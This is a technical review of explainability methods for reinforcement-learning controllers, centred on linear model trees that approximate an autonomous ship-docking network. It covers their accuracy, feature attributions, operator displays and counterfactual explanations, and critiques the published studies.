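The program never revises a split, so a poor choice near the root affects everything below it. Czajkowski and Kretowski (2014), in *Evolutionary Induction of Global Model Trees with Specialized Operators and Memetic Extensions*, constructed a dataset that a tree with four linear leaves fits exactly. M5, which chooses splits by the spread of the outputs, put its first split in the wrong place and needed more than 18 linear functions. An evolutionary search, which varies and selects whole trees, found the best tree. The docking program should avoid some of M5's mistakes because it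 fits linear functions before comparing splits. But it is still greedy, so some of its 681 leaves may be there only to correct earlier splits.

Gjærum and colleagues found that getting balanced data was the most important and most difficult part of the work. They first built a tree from randomly sampled states. They then let this tree steer the ship, took more samples from the runs that failed, and built a new tree from the larger dataset. After ten rounds, they compared the trees on separate validation data and chose the ninth. The procedure resembles DAgger but adds states only from failed runs. It is slow because each round requires building a new tree from a larger dataset.

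### One tree for all five commands

Gjærum and colleagues chose to build a single tree that predicts all five commands rather than a separate tree for each. Each leaf contains five linear functions, and the program scores a split by the average error over the five commands.

The commands must first be put on a common scale. Without scaling, an error of 10% of the range would be 18 degrees for an angle and 10 kN for the tunnel thruster. Squaring these errors gives 324 and 100, so the program would favour splits that reduce the angle errors.

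One tree is much faster to build than five, and a person checking a decision has only one path to follow. But all the commands must share the same regions. A split may help the tunnel thruster, which reverses there, but not the stern thrusters. It still divides the stern thrusters' data in two, leaving fewer states for fitting each function. Each of five separate trees could place its splits to suit one command. Neither docking study compares the accuracy of the two designs.

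The later trees omit the contact input, so each linear function has eight coefficients and a constant, and each leaf has 45 numbers. Even with shared splits, the 312-leaf tree has about 14,000 numbers in its leaves, plus 311 thresholds. This total is less than a tenth of the number of weights in the network, and only 45 of the leaf numbers apply to any one state.

### Splitting on position first

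In their second study, Gjærum and colleagues introduced ordered feature splitting. The program searches for a split in three groups of inputs, in this order:

1. the two distances to the berth and the heading difference
2. the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle
3. the three velocities

It moves to the next group only if it finds no permitted split in the current one. The linear functions in the leaves still use all eight inputs, so a command can depend on the ship's speed even if no test on the path to that leaf uses it.

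The minimum error reduction required for a split determines how soon the program considers velocities. If any reduction is enough, a position split will almost always qualify until too few states remain, and the tree will rarely test velocities. Gjærum and colleagues call these minimums essential to the outcome. They ordered the variables to match the logic of ship guidance systems and recommend trying other orders.

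Whenever the program finds a split in the first group, it has to test three inputs instead of eight. Gjærum and colleagues found that this cut the build time of two small trees by about 30%, from 75 to 53 seconds with 10 leaves and from 171 to 118 seconds with 50. They also judged that ordered splits make the ten rounds of resampling unnecessary, and skipping them should save far more time. The new trees are also easier to navigate, because tests on similar inputs lie close together and the upper levels work roughly like a map of the harbour.

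The trees also became more accurate, which is surprising because the search had fewer options. A plausible reason is that a greedy program picks the split that helps most at that step. It might split on speed at the root even if dividing the harbour by position first would make the later splits more effective. The fixed order prevents that choice. Gjærum concludes in the thesis *Machine learning in robotics* that adding domain knowledge improved both accuracy and building time, but the second docking study gives results for only one order. Testing other orders would show whether this particular knowledge matters or whether any restriction on the search would help.

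### Errors on recorded states

The table shows the mean absolute error of each tree's commands. The 681-leaf tree comes from the first study and the others from the second.

| | 681 leaves | 467 leaves | 312 leaves | 100 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for splits | greedy | greedy | ordered | ordered |
| Depth of shallowest and deepest leaves | 5, 15 | 3, 16 | 3, 12 | 3, 11 |
| Force of stern thruster 1 (kN) | 15.84 | 11.85 | 3.55 | 4.57 |
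| Force of stern thruster 2 (kN) | 14.23 | 9.04 | 3.33 | 4.02 |
| Force of tunnel thruster (kN) | 9.08 | 3.84 | 1.30 | 1.77 |
| Angle of stern thruster 1 (degrees) | 16.61 | 7.90 | 2.46 | 3.43 |
| Angle of stern thruster 2 (degrees) | 13.75 | 14.09 | 3.66 | 4.81 |

The first tree's errors are 7.6% to 9.3% of each command's range, and the 312-leaf tree's are 1.3% to 2.1%. Gjærum and colleagues tested the two trees on different data, though they present the difference as an improvement. In the first study, they used 1,000 runs from random starting points and cut each run off at step 800. By then the ship had usually reached the berth and was cycling through the same few states, where the tree copied the network well. In the second study, the network steered the ship from 1,000 starting points, with 800 used for training, 50 for validation and 150 for testing.

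They don't mention a cut at step 800 when describing the second test. A run can last up to 2,500 steps, so without the cut the easy states at the berth would lower the average error. For example, an error of 9% for 800 steps followed by 1% for 1,700 steps averages 3.6%.

The comparison within the second study is more reliable because all three trees were given the same test. The 312-leaf tree's errors were between 26% and 37% of the 467-leaf tree's, and even the 100-leaf tree was more accurate than the 467-leaf tree on every command. Selection may explain part of the gap, since Gjærum and colleagues show the two best trees with ordered splits and only one greedy tree. It is also unclear whether the greedy tree's training data included resampled states. Still, Gjærum and colleagues report consistently better results with ordered splits, and selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference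 this large.

Increasing the number of leaves from 100 to 312 reduced the errors by only 17% to 28%. Gjærum and colleagues considered even 100 leaves too many for a person to simulate, so they saw no reason to give up accuracy for a smaller tree. Checking a single decision takes at most 12 tests in the larger tree and 11 in the smaller one.

A low average error can hide occasional large errors. For errors that follow a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. For the 312-leaf tree, the ratio is between 2.1 and 2.8, which suggests that most errors are very small and a few are much larger. It also matters where the large errors occur. The first tree usually made its largest errors early in a run, far from the harbour, where its commands followed the network's but were noisy. Gjærum and colleagues don't give a similar breakdown for the later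 trees.

All the test states in the second study come from runs in which the network steered the ship, which suits a surrogate. Dividing the data by starting point was also sensible, because neighbouring states in a run are nearly identical, and having some of them in the training data would make the test too easy. But the test does not measure a tree's accuracy in the states it would reach if it were steering.

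### Comparing forces, paths and rewards

Gjærum and colleagues calculated the total forward force Fₓ, the total sideways force F_y and the turning moment T as follows:

$$F_x=\sum_{i=1}^{3}f_i\cos\alpha_i,\qquad F_y=\sum_{i=1}^{3}f_i\sin\alpha_i,\qquad T=\sum_{i=1}^{3}f_i\,(\ell_{ix}\sin\alpha_i-\ell_{iy}\cos\alpha_i)$$

Thruster i has force fᵢ, angle αᵢ and position (ℓᵢₓ, ℓᵢᵧ) on the ship. Suppose the network sets the two stern thrusters to 50 kN each, straight ahead, while the tree sets them to 57.7 kN each, at angles of 30 and −30 degrees. If the thrusters sit symmetrically on either side of the ship's centre line, both settings produce 100 kN forward, no sideways force and no turning moment. All four of the tree's commands are wrong, but the ship would move in the same way. Errors can also add up. If both forward forces are 8.5 kN too high, which is 5% of the range, the total is 17 kN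 too high.

Gjærum and colleagues plotted these totals for two runs with the network steering. The tree's forces and moments were very similar to the network's, but sometimes changed abruptly at the boundary between two leaves. They give no average difference, so we can't tell from the plots how much of the output error is harmless. Schöne and colleagues avoid abrupt changes in their trees by blending the outputs of overlapping leaves, but this makes each command harder to explain because several sets of coefficients contribute to it.

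When the first tree steered the ship itself, it failed about 3% more often than the network. Gjærum and colleagues don't give the network's own failure rate, so it is unclear whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the network failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, the tree would have failed in about 130 under the first reading and about 103 under the second. In both cases, the tree controlled the ship nearly as well as the network despite its large output errors. The resampling probably helped, because it had added states from earlier trees' failed runs to the training data.

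For the later trees, the paper reports only individual runs, without failure rates, and its text and captions partly conflict. In one run, the ship must go backwards and then straighten up while controlling its forward and sideways motion. According to the text, the trees with 312 and 100 leaves completed this run and the 467-leaf tree touched the harbour limits near the end. According to the caption, all three failed. Another run requires no turn but passes close to the harbour limits. All three trees also failed this run according to the caption, while the only result given in the text is that the 312-leaf tree did best. The two captions are identical, so one may be a copying mistake, but Gjærum and colleagues left both unchanged in the published journal version.

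The 312-leaf tree docks successfully in two further runs. In one, its path and rewards closely match the network's. In the other, it takes the different but workable route and earns less reward than the network. The program that built the tree had no information about rewards.

Without failure rates, the case for dropping the resampling is weaker. Resampling was meant to improve the tree in the states it reaches when it steers the ship, but the evidence that resampling is unnecessary is mainly low error in states the network reaches. The later trees are probably better surrogates than the first one, but it is unknown whether they are also better controllers.

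### Disagreement as an alarm

In the first study, the tree and the network differed most in runs where the network failed. Gjærum and colleagues suggest this may be because the tree had too little data from those areas, because the areas are complex enough to need more leaves, or because the network never found a proper strategy there. Docking may even be impossible from some starting positions, for example if the ship is already moving too fast towards the harbour. The researchers propose that a system could detect disagreement between the tree and the network and alert a human overseer.

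The alarm would need little extra computation because the tree is already running, but the evidence that it would work is indirect. Gjærum and colleagues saw the disagreement in the paths of separate runs, one steered by the network and the other by the tree. On a real ship, only the network steers, so the alarm would have to compare the commands that the network and the tree compute for the same state. The effects of small differences in commands can build up, so the two paths may end up far apart even if the network and the tree never clearly disagreed on a command.

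False alarms are another problem. The first tree's largest errors were usually far from the harbour, so a simple threshold would often trigger the alarm where there is little danger. Suppose the network fails in 5% of runs, and the alarm goes off in 80% of those runs and in 20% of the successful ones. 1,000 runs would then produce 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones. Comparing total forces instead of commands might help, because the alarm would then ignore differences between thruster settings that have the same effect.

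The alarm would also miss any mistake that the tree copies accurately, because the tree and the network would agree even if the ship were about to hit the quay. A more faithful tree copies more of the network's mistakes, so improving the tree's fidelity could make the alarm less effective.

Disagreement is more useful as a warning about the explanation itself. If the tree's command is far from the network's, its coefficients describe an action the ship isn't taking, so a display could withhold the explanation. This would work even if disagreement didn't predict accidents. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, however.

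### Later work on the docking trees

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021), by Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, compares LMTs with SHAP and LIME on a PPO-trained docking network. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022), Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues reused the 312-leaf tree for a different kind of explanation and assumed it was accurate enough. Gjærum's thesis also includes a 2023 journal paper, written with Strümke, Løver, Miller and Lekkas, on model tree methods for robots. The review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes how the trees grow deeper in more complex parts of the state space.

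The three follow-up papers share authors with the original docking study, so none of them is an independent replication. One would be valuable, because Green and Sheppard obtained much weaker results in Cart Pole when they retested linear model U-trees. A replication of the docking study could have the 312-leaf tree and the network each steer the ship from several hundred new starting points, with and without wind, and count how often the ship touches the quay under each controller.

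## An autonomous ship docking: feature attributions shown during operation

At every time step during docking, the network and the model tree receive the same state. The state leads to one leaf of the tree, and a program turns that leaf's coefficients into feature attributions and displays them. The thrusters receive only the network's five commands, so a wrong explanation can't affect the ship unless a person acts on it.

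### From coefficients to attributions

For each command, Gjærum and colleagues calculate the attribution of input i as

$$I_i=\frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

where wᵢ is the input's coefficient in the active leaf and xᵢ is its current value. A positive attribution means that the input's term raises the command, and a negative one means that it lowers it. Ignoring signs, the attributions for one command add up to 100%. With eight inputs and five commands, each time step produces 40 attributions.

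Suppose a leaf computes one command as y = 0.6x − 0.3u + 0.1, where x is a distance and u a speed, both scaled to small numbers. At x = 0.5 and u = 1, the two terms are 0.3 and −0.3, so the attributions are +50% and −50%. The terms cancel, so the output of 0.1 comes entirely from the constant, which the attribution formula leaves out.

The percentages also don't show how large the terms are. At x = 0.005 and u = 0.01, the attributions are again +50% and −50%, although each term is now only 0.003 and hardly affects the thruster.

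### The choice of zero

If the same distance is measured from 0.5 instead of 0, the function becomes y = 0.6x′ − 0.3u + 0.4, where x′ = x − 0.5. In the same state, x′ is 0, so the attributions are 0% for distance and −100% for speed. The explanation changes even though the ship, its state and the command are the same. Changing the unit doesn't affect the attributions. If the distance is in centimetres instead of metres, its value is 100 times larger and its coefficient 100 times smaller, so their product stays the same.

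The problem affects every method that multiplies an input by the slope of the output. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated it with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had the same weights, outputs and slopes, but multiplying the slopes by the pixel values gave different attributions. By choosing the shift, the researchers could also produce a misleading attribution of their own design.

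Shapley values avoid this dependence by measuring each input from its average. If the inputs of a linear function are independent, revealing input i changes the expected output by the same amount whichever other inputs are already known. Averaging over all orders therefore leaves

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average value of the input. Moving the zero point shifts the value and the average equally, so their difference stays the same. The table compares these measures for the example.

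| Measure at x = 0.5 and u = 1 | Distance x | Speed u |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Attribution, distance measured from 0 | +50% | −50% |
| Attribution, distance measured from 0.5 | 0% | −100% |
| Shapley value, if the averages are 0.3 and 0.2 | +0.12 | −0.24 |

With these averages, the average output is 0.22. Adding 0.12 and subtracting 0.24 gives the actual output of 0.10.

The Shapley value depends on which states go into the average. Suppose a ship averages 120 metres from the berth during the first 800 steps of a run and then stays at the berth for 1,700 steps. The average distance is 120 metres if the recordings stop at step 800, but only 38.4 metres if they include the whole run. For a ship at the berth, the Shapley value of distance is about three times as large with the first average as with the second.

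The ship's inputs have natural zero points, namely the berth, the desired heading and standstill, but a natural zero can still make an attribution misleading. The direction of the nearest obstacle is measured from the ship's heading, so it is zero when the obstacle is dead ahead. Its attribution is then 0%, even if the command depends heavily on it. The obstacle's distance also approaches zero as the ship gets closer. With fixed coefficients, both terms would be smallest just before the ship hit the obstacle head-on.

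### One docking run

In their first study, Gjærum and colleagues plotted the attributions for a run in which the network reached the berth after about 750 steps. For about the first 250 steps, the two distances to the berth and the heading difference mostly had the largest attributions. From then until about step 750, the attributions were least decisive. Once the ship was at the berth, the commands and attributions began repeating in a cycle, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle had the largest attributions for all five commands.

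The formula could produce much of this pattern even if the network followed a single rule throughout, so the pattern does not establish that the network first aims for the berth and later concentrates on keeping clear of the quay. Suppose a command always equals 0.001x + 0.005d, where x is the distance to the berth in metres and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. The berth distance then has an attribution of 75% at x = 300 and d = 20, but only 0.4% at x = 0.1 and d = 5. Plotting the coefficients as well would show how much of the change comes from the tree's rule and how much from the ship's position.

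Gjærum and colleagues defend the attributions at the berth by looking at which inputs were still changing. The obstacle's distance and direction and the ship's turning velocity changed most, while the two distances to the berth were nearly constant. Since the network always gives the same output for the same input, they reason that the changing inputs must have caused the changes in the commands.

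This explains changes in the command well, but the formula divides up the command itself, so an input that never changes can have a large attribution if its value is far from zero. For a ship lying alongside a quay, the direction of the nearest obstacle is such an input, because the quay is off to one side. The turning velocity also changed a lot, but it wasn't among the inputs with the largest attributions. This may be because a ship holding its heading turns slowly one way and then the other, so its turning velocity stays close to zero.

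Near the berth, the formula can also give small attributions to the inputs that matter most for staying there. Suppose a leaf computes a command as 0.8x + 0.01d, where x is the distance to the berthing point and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, both in metres. If the ship is 1 centimetre from the berthing point and 5 metres from the obstacle, the two terms are 0.008 and 0.05, so the obstacle distance gets 86% of the attribution and the berth distance only 14%. But if a gust moved the ship by half a metre, the berth distance would change the command by 0.4 and the obstacle distance by at most 0.005, so the network relies almost entirely on the berth distance to hold the ship in place.

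The coefficients are more useful to an operator who wants to know how the ship would respond to a disturbance. They have different units, so a display could multiply each by a standard change, such as one metre or one degree. Kindermans and colleagues found that slopes alone passed their test, because shifting the inputs doesn't change them.

### Paths, leaf boundaries and coupled thrusters

The attributions come only from the active leaf and leave out the tests that led to it. Gjærum and colleagues describe this as an important limitation, and it is easiest to see in a leaf with a constant output. In the earlier example of the rudder controller u = clip(−2e, −1, 1), the active leaf returns −1 for any heading error e above 0.5. Its coefficient is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no attribution, even though the heading error is the only input and the reason the command is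 −1.

A leaf that is almost constant can be more misleading than a fully constant one, because it still produces attributions. Such leaves are likely wherever a thruster runs at full power, because the docking network's tanh function is almost flat there. If the constant is 0.99 and the two input terms are 0.0002 and −0.0001, the attributions are +67% and −33%. A display should hide the attributions when the terms are this small.

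The ship's position affects the commands partly by selecting the leaf, and the attributions leave out this influence because they don't include the path through the tree. This omission matters more with ordered feature splitting, which puts the tests on position near the root.

Adding the path to the explanation isn't straightforward, because a test on the path may have nothing to do with the command. Gjærum and colleagues warn that a tree can contain irrelevant splits even when it has no redundant branches. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) nevertheless combines the path with attributions. Its method generates artificial data around one state and fits an LMT to them. The tree provides a rule describing the surrounding region, and the leaf provides the attributions. The docking tree could provide a rule without further fitting. Several tests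 on the same input reduce to one range, so "below 200 metres", "below 80 metres" and "at least 30 metres" become "between 30 and 80 metres".

Attributions can also jump when the ship crosses from one leaf's region into another, even if the command doesn't. Suppose the leaf with y = 0.6x − 0.3u + 0.1 covers distances below 0.5, and the next leaf has y = 0.1x − 0.3u + 0.35. At x = 0.5 and u = 1, both give a command of 0.1, but the attributions change from +50% and −50% to +14% and −86%. In the docking run, they changed quickly for this reason. Some jumps reflect real changes in the network, whose slopes also change abruptly when a neuron switches on or off. Others come only from the tree's boundaries, and the display doesn't show which kind a jump is.

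The last limitation is that the tree explains each stern thruster's force and angle commands separately, so even the angle of an idle thruster gets a full set of attributions. *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents*, a follow-up by Gjærum, Lekkas and colleagues, found that a tree needs multiple outputs to capture the dependencies between coupled commands. One tree for all five commands meets that condition, but each leaf still has a separate linear function for each command.

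The coefficients could be combined to explain the push that a thruster gives the ship. A thruster with force f and angle α pushes forward with f cos α. If input i changes slightly, this push changes at the rate

$$w_i^{f}\cos\alpha-f\,w_i^{\alpha}\sin\alpha$$

where the two w's are the input's coefficients for the force and the angle, with the angle in radians. When f is zero, the second term disappears and the irrelevant angle drops out of the explanation. Adding up these rates for all three thrusters would show how each input affects the total forward push. The same method works for the sideways push and the turning moment.

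### The developer's display and the operator's

Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for operators. Developers have analytical tools and want to find faults but may know little about ships, while operators know ships but may have no training in data analysis.

The developer's display plots all the attributions over a whole run, alongside the states and commands. Shading in the command plot marks the gap between the network's command and the tree's, so the developer can see where the tree copied the network badly and disregard the attributions there. The plots take a long time to study, so Gjærum and colleagues don't intend them for use while the ship is moving.

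The operator's display shows the ship in the harbour. It draws the thruster commands on the ship, together with the total force and turning moment, and reduces the attributions to four numbers. For each input, a program first adds up the absolute values of its attributions over the five commands:

$$I_i^{\mathrm{total}}=\sum_{a=1}^{5}|I_{i,a}|$$

It then adds these totals within four groups:

- distance to the berth, from the two berth distances
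- velocity, from the forward, sideways and turning velocities
- obstacle, from the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle
- heading, from the heading difference alone

Four numbers are much easier to read under pressure than 40, but taking absolute values removes the direction of each effect. If the ship is approaching the quay too fast and velocity has the largest total, the network might be slowing the ship down or speeding it up, and the total would be the same. The operator would have to check the thruster commands drawn on the ship, which don't depend on the tree.

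The sum also gives all five commands equal weight. Each contributes 100%, so the four totals add up to 500%. When both stern thrusters are idle, their angles have no effect but still account for 200%, or two fifths of the displayed total. Weighting each command by its effect on the ship's motion would solve this.

The groups contain different numbers of inputs, which raises velocity's share of the total. If all eight inputs had equal attributions, velocity would account for 37.5%, the berth distance and the obstacle for 25% each, and heading for 12.5%. An operator might conclude that the network relies three times as much on velocity as on heading, even though the difference comes only from the grouping.

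Gjærum and colleagues warn that a high attribution for velocity doesn't mean the ship is moving fast. The formula makes this mistake more likely, because higher speeds do increase the attribution if everything else stays the same. The reverse mistake may be more dangerous, because an operator who sees a low total for obstacles could conclude that none are near when one might be dead ahead.

Gjærum and colleagues did not test either display on users, but they recommend doing so. Researchers have tested trees on people in simulated driving, but an operator's display needs its own test. Operators could watch recorded approaches, some ending in a collision, with and without the four totals. Researchers would measure whether the totals help operators intervene in the right runs and in time.

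### Speed and agreement with LIME and SHAP

An LMT needs so little calculation that, as *Machine learning in robotics* concludes, it can produce attributions in real time even for complex robots.

Exact Shapley values for the network take far more computation. Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and the expected output for each subset is an average over many states. With 100 states per subset, one explanation needs about 25,600 runs of the network, or roughly 4 billion multiplications. SHAP programs usually sample the subsets or use shortcuts instead.

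According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas used Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the network as a black box, in their 2021 study of a docking network. In the first docking study, Gjærum and colleagues call SHAP very computationally demanding.

For a network this small, however, the extra computation may matter less than it seems, because a graphics processor that performs ten trillion multiplications a second could in theory do 4 billion in under a millisecond. A ship has room for such a processor, though a small drone may not.

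Besides LIME and SHAP, another alternative to the tree is to compute the network's slopes directly by backpropagation, the procedure used to train it. This requires access to the network's weights and, for the docking network, takes fewer than a million multiplications for all five commands. Multiplying the slopes by the inputs gives the same kind of attribution as the tree's formula, but it describes the network itself, so errors in copying the network cannot affect it. It still has the problems with the zero point and the missing constant.

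Speed alone is therefore a weak argument for using a tree to explain this network. But a tree also works without access to the network's weights, and it gives coefficients for whole regions, with a rule for when each set applies. The network's slopes describe only one exact state and may change a short distance away. Researchers could also use backpropagation to test the tree, by computing the network's slopes in the recorded states and comparing them with the coefficients in the active leaves. This would test the explanations more directly than comparing commands.

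*Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a 2020 master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, used LMTs to approximate a deep reinforcement learning controller before the docking studies did. The controller steers along a path and was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), Lillicrap and colleagues' method for continuous commands. The thesis tested trees with linear and quadratic leaves. Performance was slightly worse when an LMT replaced the network, and deeper trees copied the network more closely but were less transparent. The LMT's attributions appeared comparable to SHAP's.

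This result may not carry over to docking. LMT attributions measure inputs from zero and SHAP measures them from their averages, so the two should agree best when the averages are close to zero. The averages are probably close to zero in path following, where typical inputs are the heading error and the distance to the left or right of the path. A docking ship starts up to 400 metres from the berth, so its average distance can be far from zero. Even a tree that reproduced the controller perfectly could give very different attributions from SHAP, particularly at the berth.

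When the two methods disagree for other reasons, SHAP may reveal an error in the tree. In the earlier example, the distances to the berth and to the nearest obstacle were equal in every recorded state, and the tree used the wrong one. A version of SHAP that changes inputs independently would run the network on states where the two distances differ, showing which one the network uses. The usual objection to this version is that such states may be physically impossible, but here they would reveal an error that can't be detected from the recorded states alone.

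### Networks trained to produce attributions

Since the docking studies, researchers have made attributions faster by training a second neural network to predict them. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FastSVERL, which estimates the Shapley values of all inputs in one pass. To explain an agent's choice of action, it works in three steps:

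1. Train one network to predict the probability of each action when some inputs are hidden. It sees many states with the same visible inputs, so it learns the average over the hidden ones.
2. Train a second network to output one number per input, such that the numbers for any set of visible inputs add up to the change in probability that the first network predicts for that set.
3. Divide any remaining error equally among the inputs, so that the total is correct.

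The last step guarantees that the attributions add up to the correct total, but not that each input's share is correct. If the attributions for eight inputs add up to 0.08 too little, the step adds 0.01 to each, including those for inputs that had no effect.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on small grid worlds and on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In a version with eight inputs and 53 states, they could compute the exact values, and the estimates came close to them. Training also converged in a version with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, and took about as many updates as in a version with 24 inputs. They couldn't compute the exact values for the 36-input version, so convergence doesn't show that the estimates were right. A variant without the first network halved the training time and was more accurate in the small game.

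FastSVERL weakens the argument that Shapley values are too slow for a moving robot, but Beechey and Şimşek did not test it on robots, with continuous actions, or with users. They expect the method to adapt to continuous actions. They see continuous states as harder, because the recordings cover only a small part of the possible states.

The driving system in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to a robot in operation. It has a neural network trained to plan a simulated car's path and a small added network that explains each plan. Each explanation is six numbers, one for each driving rule or goal: avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, keeping to the speed limit, respecting the car's physical limits, driving smoothly and making progress. Each number estimates how strongly a small change in the planned path would affect the penalty for breaking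 that rule.

Computing the feature attributions exactly took 62.5 milliseconds, while estimating them with the small network took 8.2. Planning took 251 milliseconds per step without explanations and 246 with the network's explanations, so any delay was too small to measure. Exact computation raised the total to 465 milliseconds per step.

The faster explanations were less accurate. In about 29% of the planning steps, the small network ranked a different rule first than the exact computation did. Its numbers also tracked later danger less closely. On one set of test drives, its collision number had a correlation of 0.16 with the risk of a collision over the next two seconds, compared with 0.23 for the exact computation. Both correlations are weak, but they fell to almost zero when Ye and colleagues shuffled the time steps.

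An LMT can make similar mistakes, but a person can check its calculation by hand, which they cannot do with a network trained to explain another network. However, Ye and colleagues' six numbers may suit an operator better than the docking display's four, because a number for collision avoidance relates directly to the danger the operator is watching for, while an attribution for velocity has to be interpreted.

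## A pendulum and a ship: counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the controller's command would have differed if the state had been different in a given way, whereas a feature attribution divides the command for a single state among its inputs. The usual example is a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant had had more savings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), look for the "closest possible world", in which the values change as little as possible but the decision is different. They note that such a statement describes only the decision-maker and requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. For the docking ship, it would describe what the network would command, but not whether the ship would then dock.

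In their 2022 paper, Gjærum and colleagues used LMTs to find counterfactuals for a simulated pendulum and for the ship. They argue that advice to act on, which a loan applicant needs, makes little sense for a robot's state, and that the alternative state and action should instead be physically possible.

### What counts as a different command

A loan decision has two outcomes, so it is clear what a different outcome would be, but a thruster command can change slightly whenever the state does. The closest state that produces a different command may therefore be only a centimetre away, and comparing the two would explain nothing.

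Requiring a minimum change in the command can make the answer depend heavily on the minimum chosen, as Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) show in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*. Suppose a thruster's force rises from 10 kN at 20 metres from the berth to 19 kN at 25 metres, then rises slowly to 20 kN at 90 metres. For a ship at 20 metres, a minimum change of 9 kN gives the answer "25 metres", while a minimum of 10 kN gives "90 metres". Spooner and colleagues instead score each candidate by z²e^(−z²), where z is the change in the output divided by a width that the user chooses. The score is highest when the change equals that width and falls smoothly on both sides.

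Gjærum and colleagues define a counterfactual for a state x as another state x′ with the maximal change in the command and the minimal change in the state. No state literally satisfies both conditions, because the smallest change in the state is no change at all. The program therefore has to balance the two, and how it does so determines the explanation.

### Searching leaf by leaf

Spooner and colleagues prove that, for a general model, deciding whether any input leads to an output in a given target range is NP-complete. The search is much easier in an LMT with axis-aligned splits, because each leaf covers a box of inputs and computes each command with a linear function. If the user asks for a range of commands and distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, the search inside one leaf is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The answer holds for the tree,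 but the network may behave differently.

Gjærum and colleagues' method works as follows.

1. Find the leaf that contains the current state.
2. Order the leaves by how many internal nodes lie on the route to them through the tree, starting with the current leaf.
3. In the first leaf on the list, search for the state that best balances a small change in the inputs against a large change in the commands. The state must lie within the leaf's box and respect any known limits on inputs and outputs.
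4. Give that state to the network and record the commands it returns.
5. Report the difference between the two states and the difference between the network's two sets of commands. Move to the next leaf if the user wants another explanation.

The ordering relies on the tree having placed similar regions near each other. This often fails at a boundary high in the tree. Suppose the root splits the harbour at 100 metres from the berth, and the next node splits the nearer part at 50 metres. For a ship at 99 metres, the program searches the 50–100 metre leaf first, then the 0–50 metre leaf, and last the region beyond 100 metres, although the ship is one metre away from that region.

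The ship's tree is prone to this because it is built to test position first. Leaves for two neighbouring patches of water can be on opposite sides of the root, while leaves for the same patch at different speeds are close together. Where the lower tests are on velocity, the first counterfactuals will tend to change the speed, even if a small change of position would have had the same effect.

The pseudocode for ordering the leaves also stops when it reaches the root, so it never lists any leaf on the other side of the root's test. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes an ordering of all the leaves, but anyone who copied the pseudocode would miss the leaves that cover part of the harbour.

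A program would avoid both problems by measuring the actual distance to each leaf, adding up how far each input's current value lies outside the leaf's range. With 312 leaves and eight inputs, this takes about 2,500 short calculations. The program could also search every leaf and keep the best result. Gjærum and colleagues mention that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada do this for classification trees with axis-aligned splits, where it guarantees the best answer the tree can give.

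### Correcting the objective

The function that the program minimises in step 3 has signs that conflict with the explanation in the text. It is the same in both available versions of the paper. Gjærum and colleagues want few inputs to change, but the printed function subtracts the number of changed inputs, which rewards changing more of them. The form that the text intends is

$$\min_{x'}\;|x-x'|-(y-y')^2+\lVert x-x'\rVert_0$$

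where y is the current command, y′ is the leaf's command in the new state, and the last term counts the inputs that differ.

A second function handles requests such as "Why did the ship do this instead of Y?" The new command should be as close as possible to Y, but the printed version subtracts the squared distance to Y and so rewards commands far from it. The intended form is

$$\min_{x'}\;|x-x'|+(Y-y')^2+\lVert x-x'\rVert_0+\lVert y-y'\rVert_0$$

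For example, the rudder controller u = clip(−2e, −1, 1) gives a command of −0.6 at a heading error of 0.3. Suppose an operator asks why the rudder isn't straight, which sets Y = 0, and the program searches the middle leaf, which covers errors from −0.5 to 0.5. The printed function selects an error of 0.5 and a command of −1, which is further from straight than the original. The corrected function, without the two counts, selects an error of 0.125 and a command of −0.25.

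That answer still falls short of the requested command because the function also penalises changing the state. If the counts were included at full weight, any change would add a further penalty of 2, which is more than it could gain, so the program would return the original state. Gjærum and colleagues call tuning this function crucial, and each term needs its own weight.

Without a requested command, the corrected first function selects a heading error of −0.5, the most distant state in the same leaf. The explanation is then that the command would have been 1 instead of −0.6 if the heading error had been −0.5 instead of 0.3. The squared change in the command grows faster than the distance, so on any straight line away from the current state, the best point within a leaf is at one end. Unless a limit on the commands changes this, the program returns either the current state or a state at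 the edge of a leaf's region. Asking for the largest change therefore tends to produce extreme examples, and requesting a particular command or range is usually more useful.

The result also depends on the units. If the program measured the heading error in hundredths, the same change would count as 80 instead of 0.8, and the program would make no change. The ship's inputs include distances, angles and speeds, so they need a common scale before the program adds up their changes.

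The printed limits are also wrong, because they require a new input to be above its upper limit and below its lower one, which is impossible. The program that produced the results presumably had the limits the right way round, but the paper alone doesn't show which signs the program used in the objective.

### Why the network supplies the action

The tree finds the alternative state, but the explanation uses the network's commands in both states. Suppose the ship is 50 metres from the berth and moving forward, and the tree predicts that a stern thruster would reverse at 35 metres with a force of −20 kN. If the network returns −5 kN for that state, the explanation gives −5 kN. The explanation is therefore true of the network however poorly the tree approximates it. An attribution may not be, because its coefficients come from the tree.

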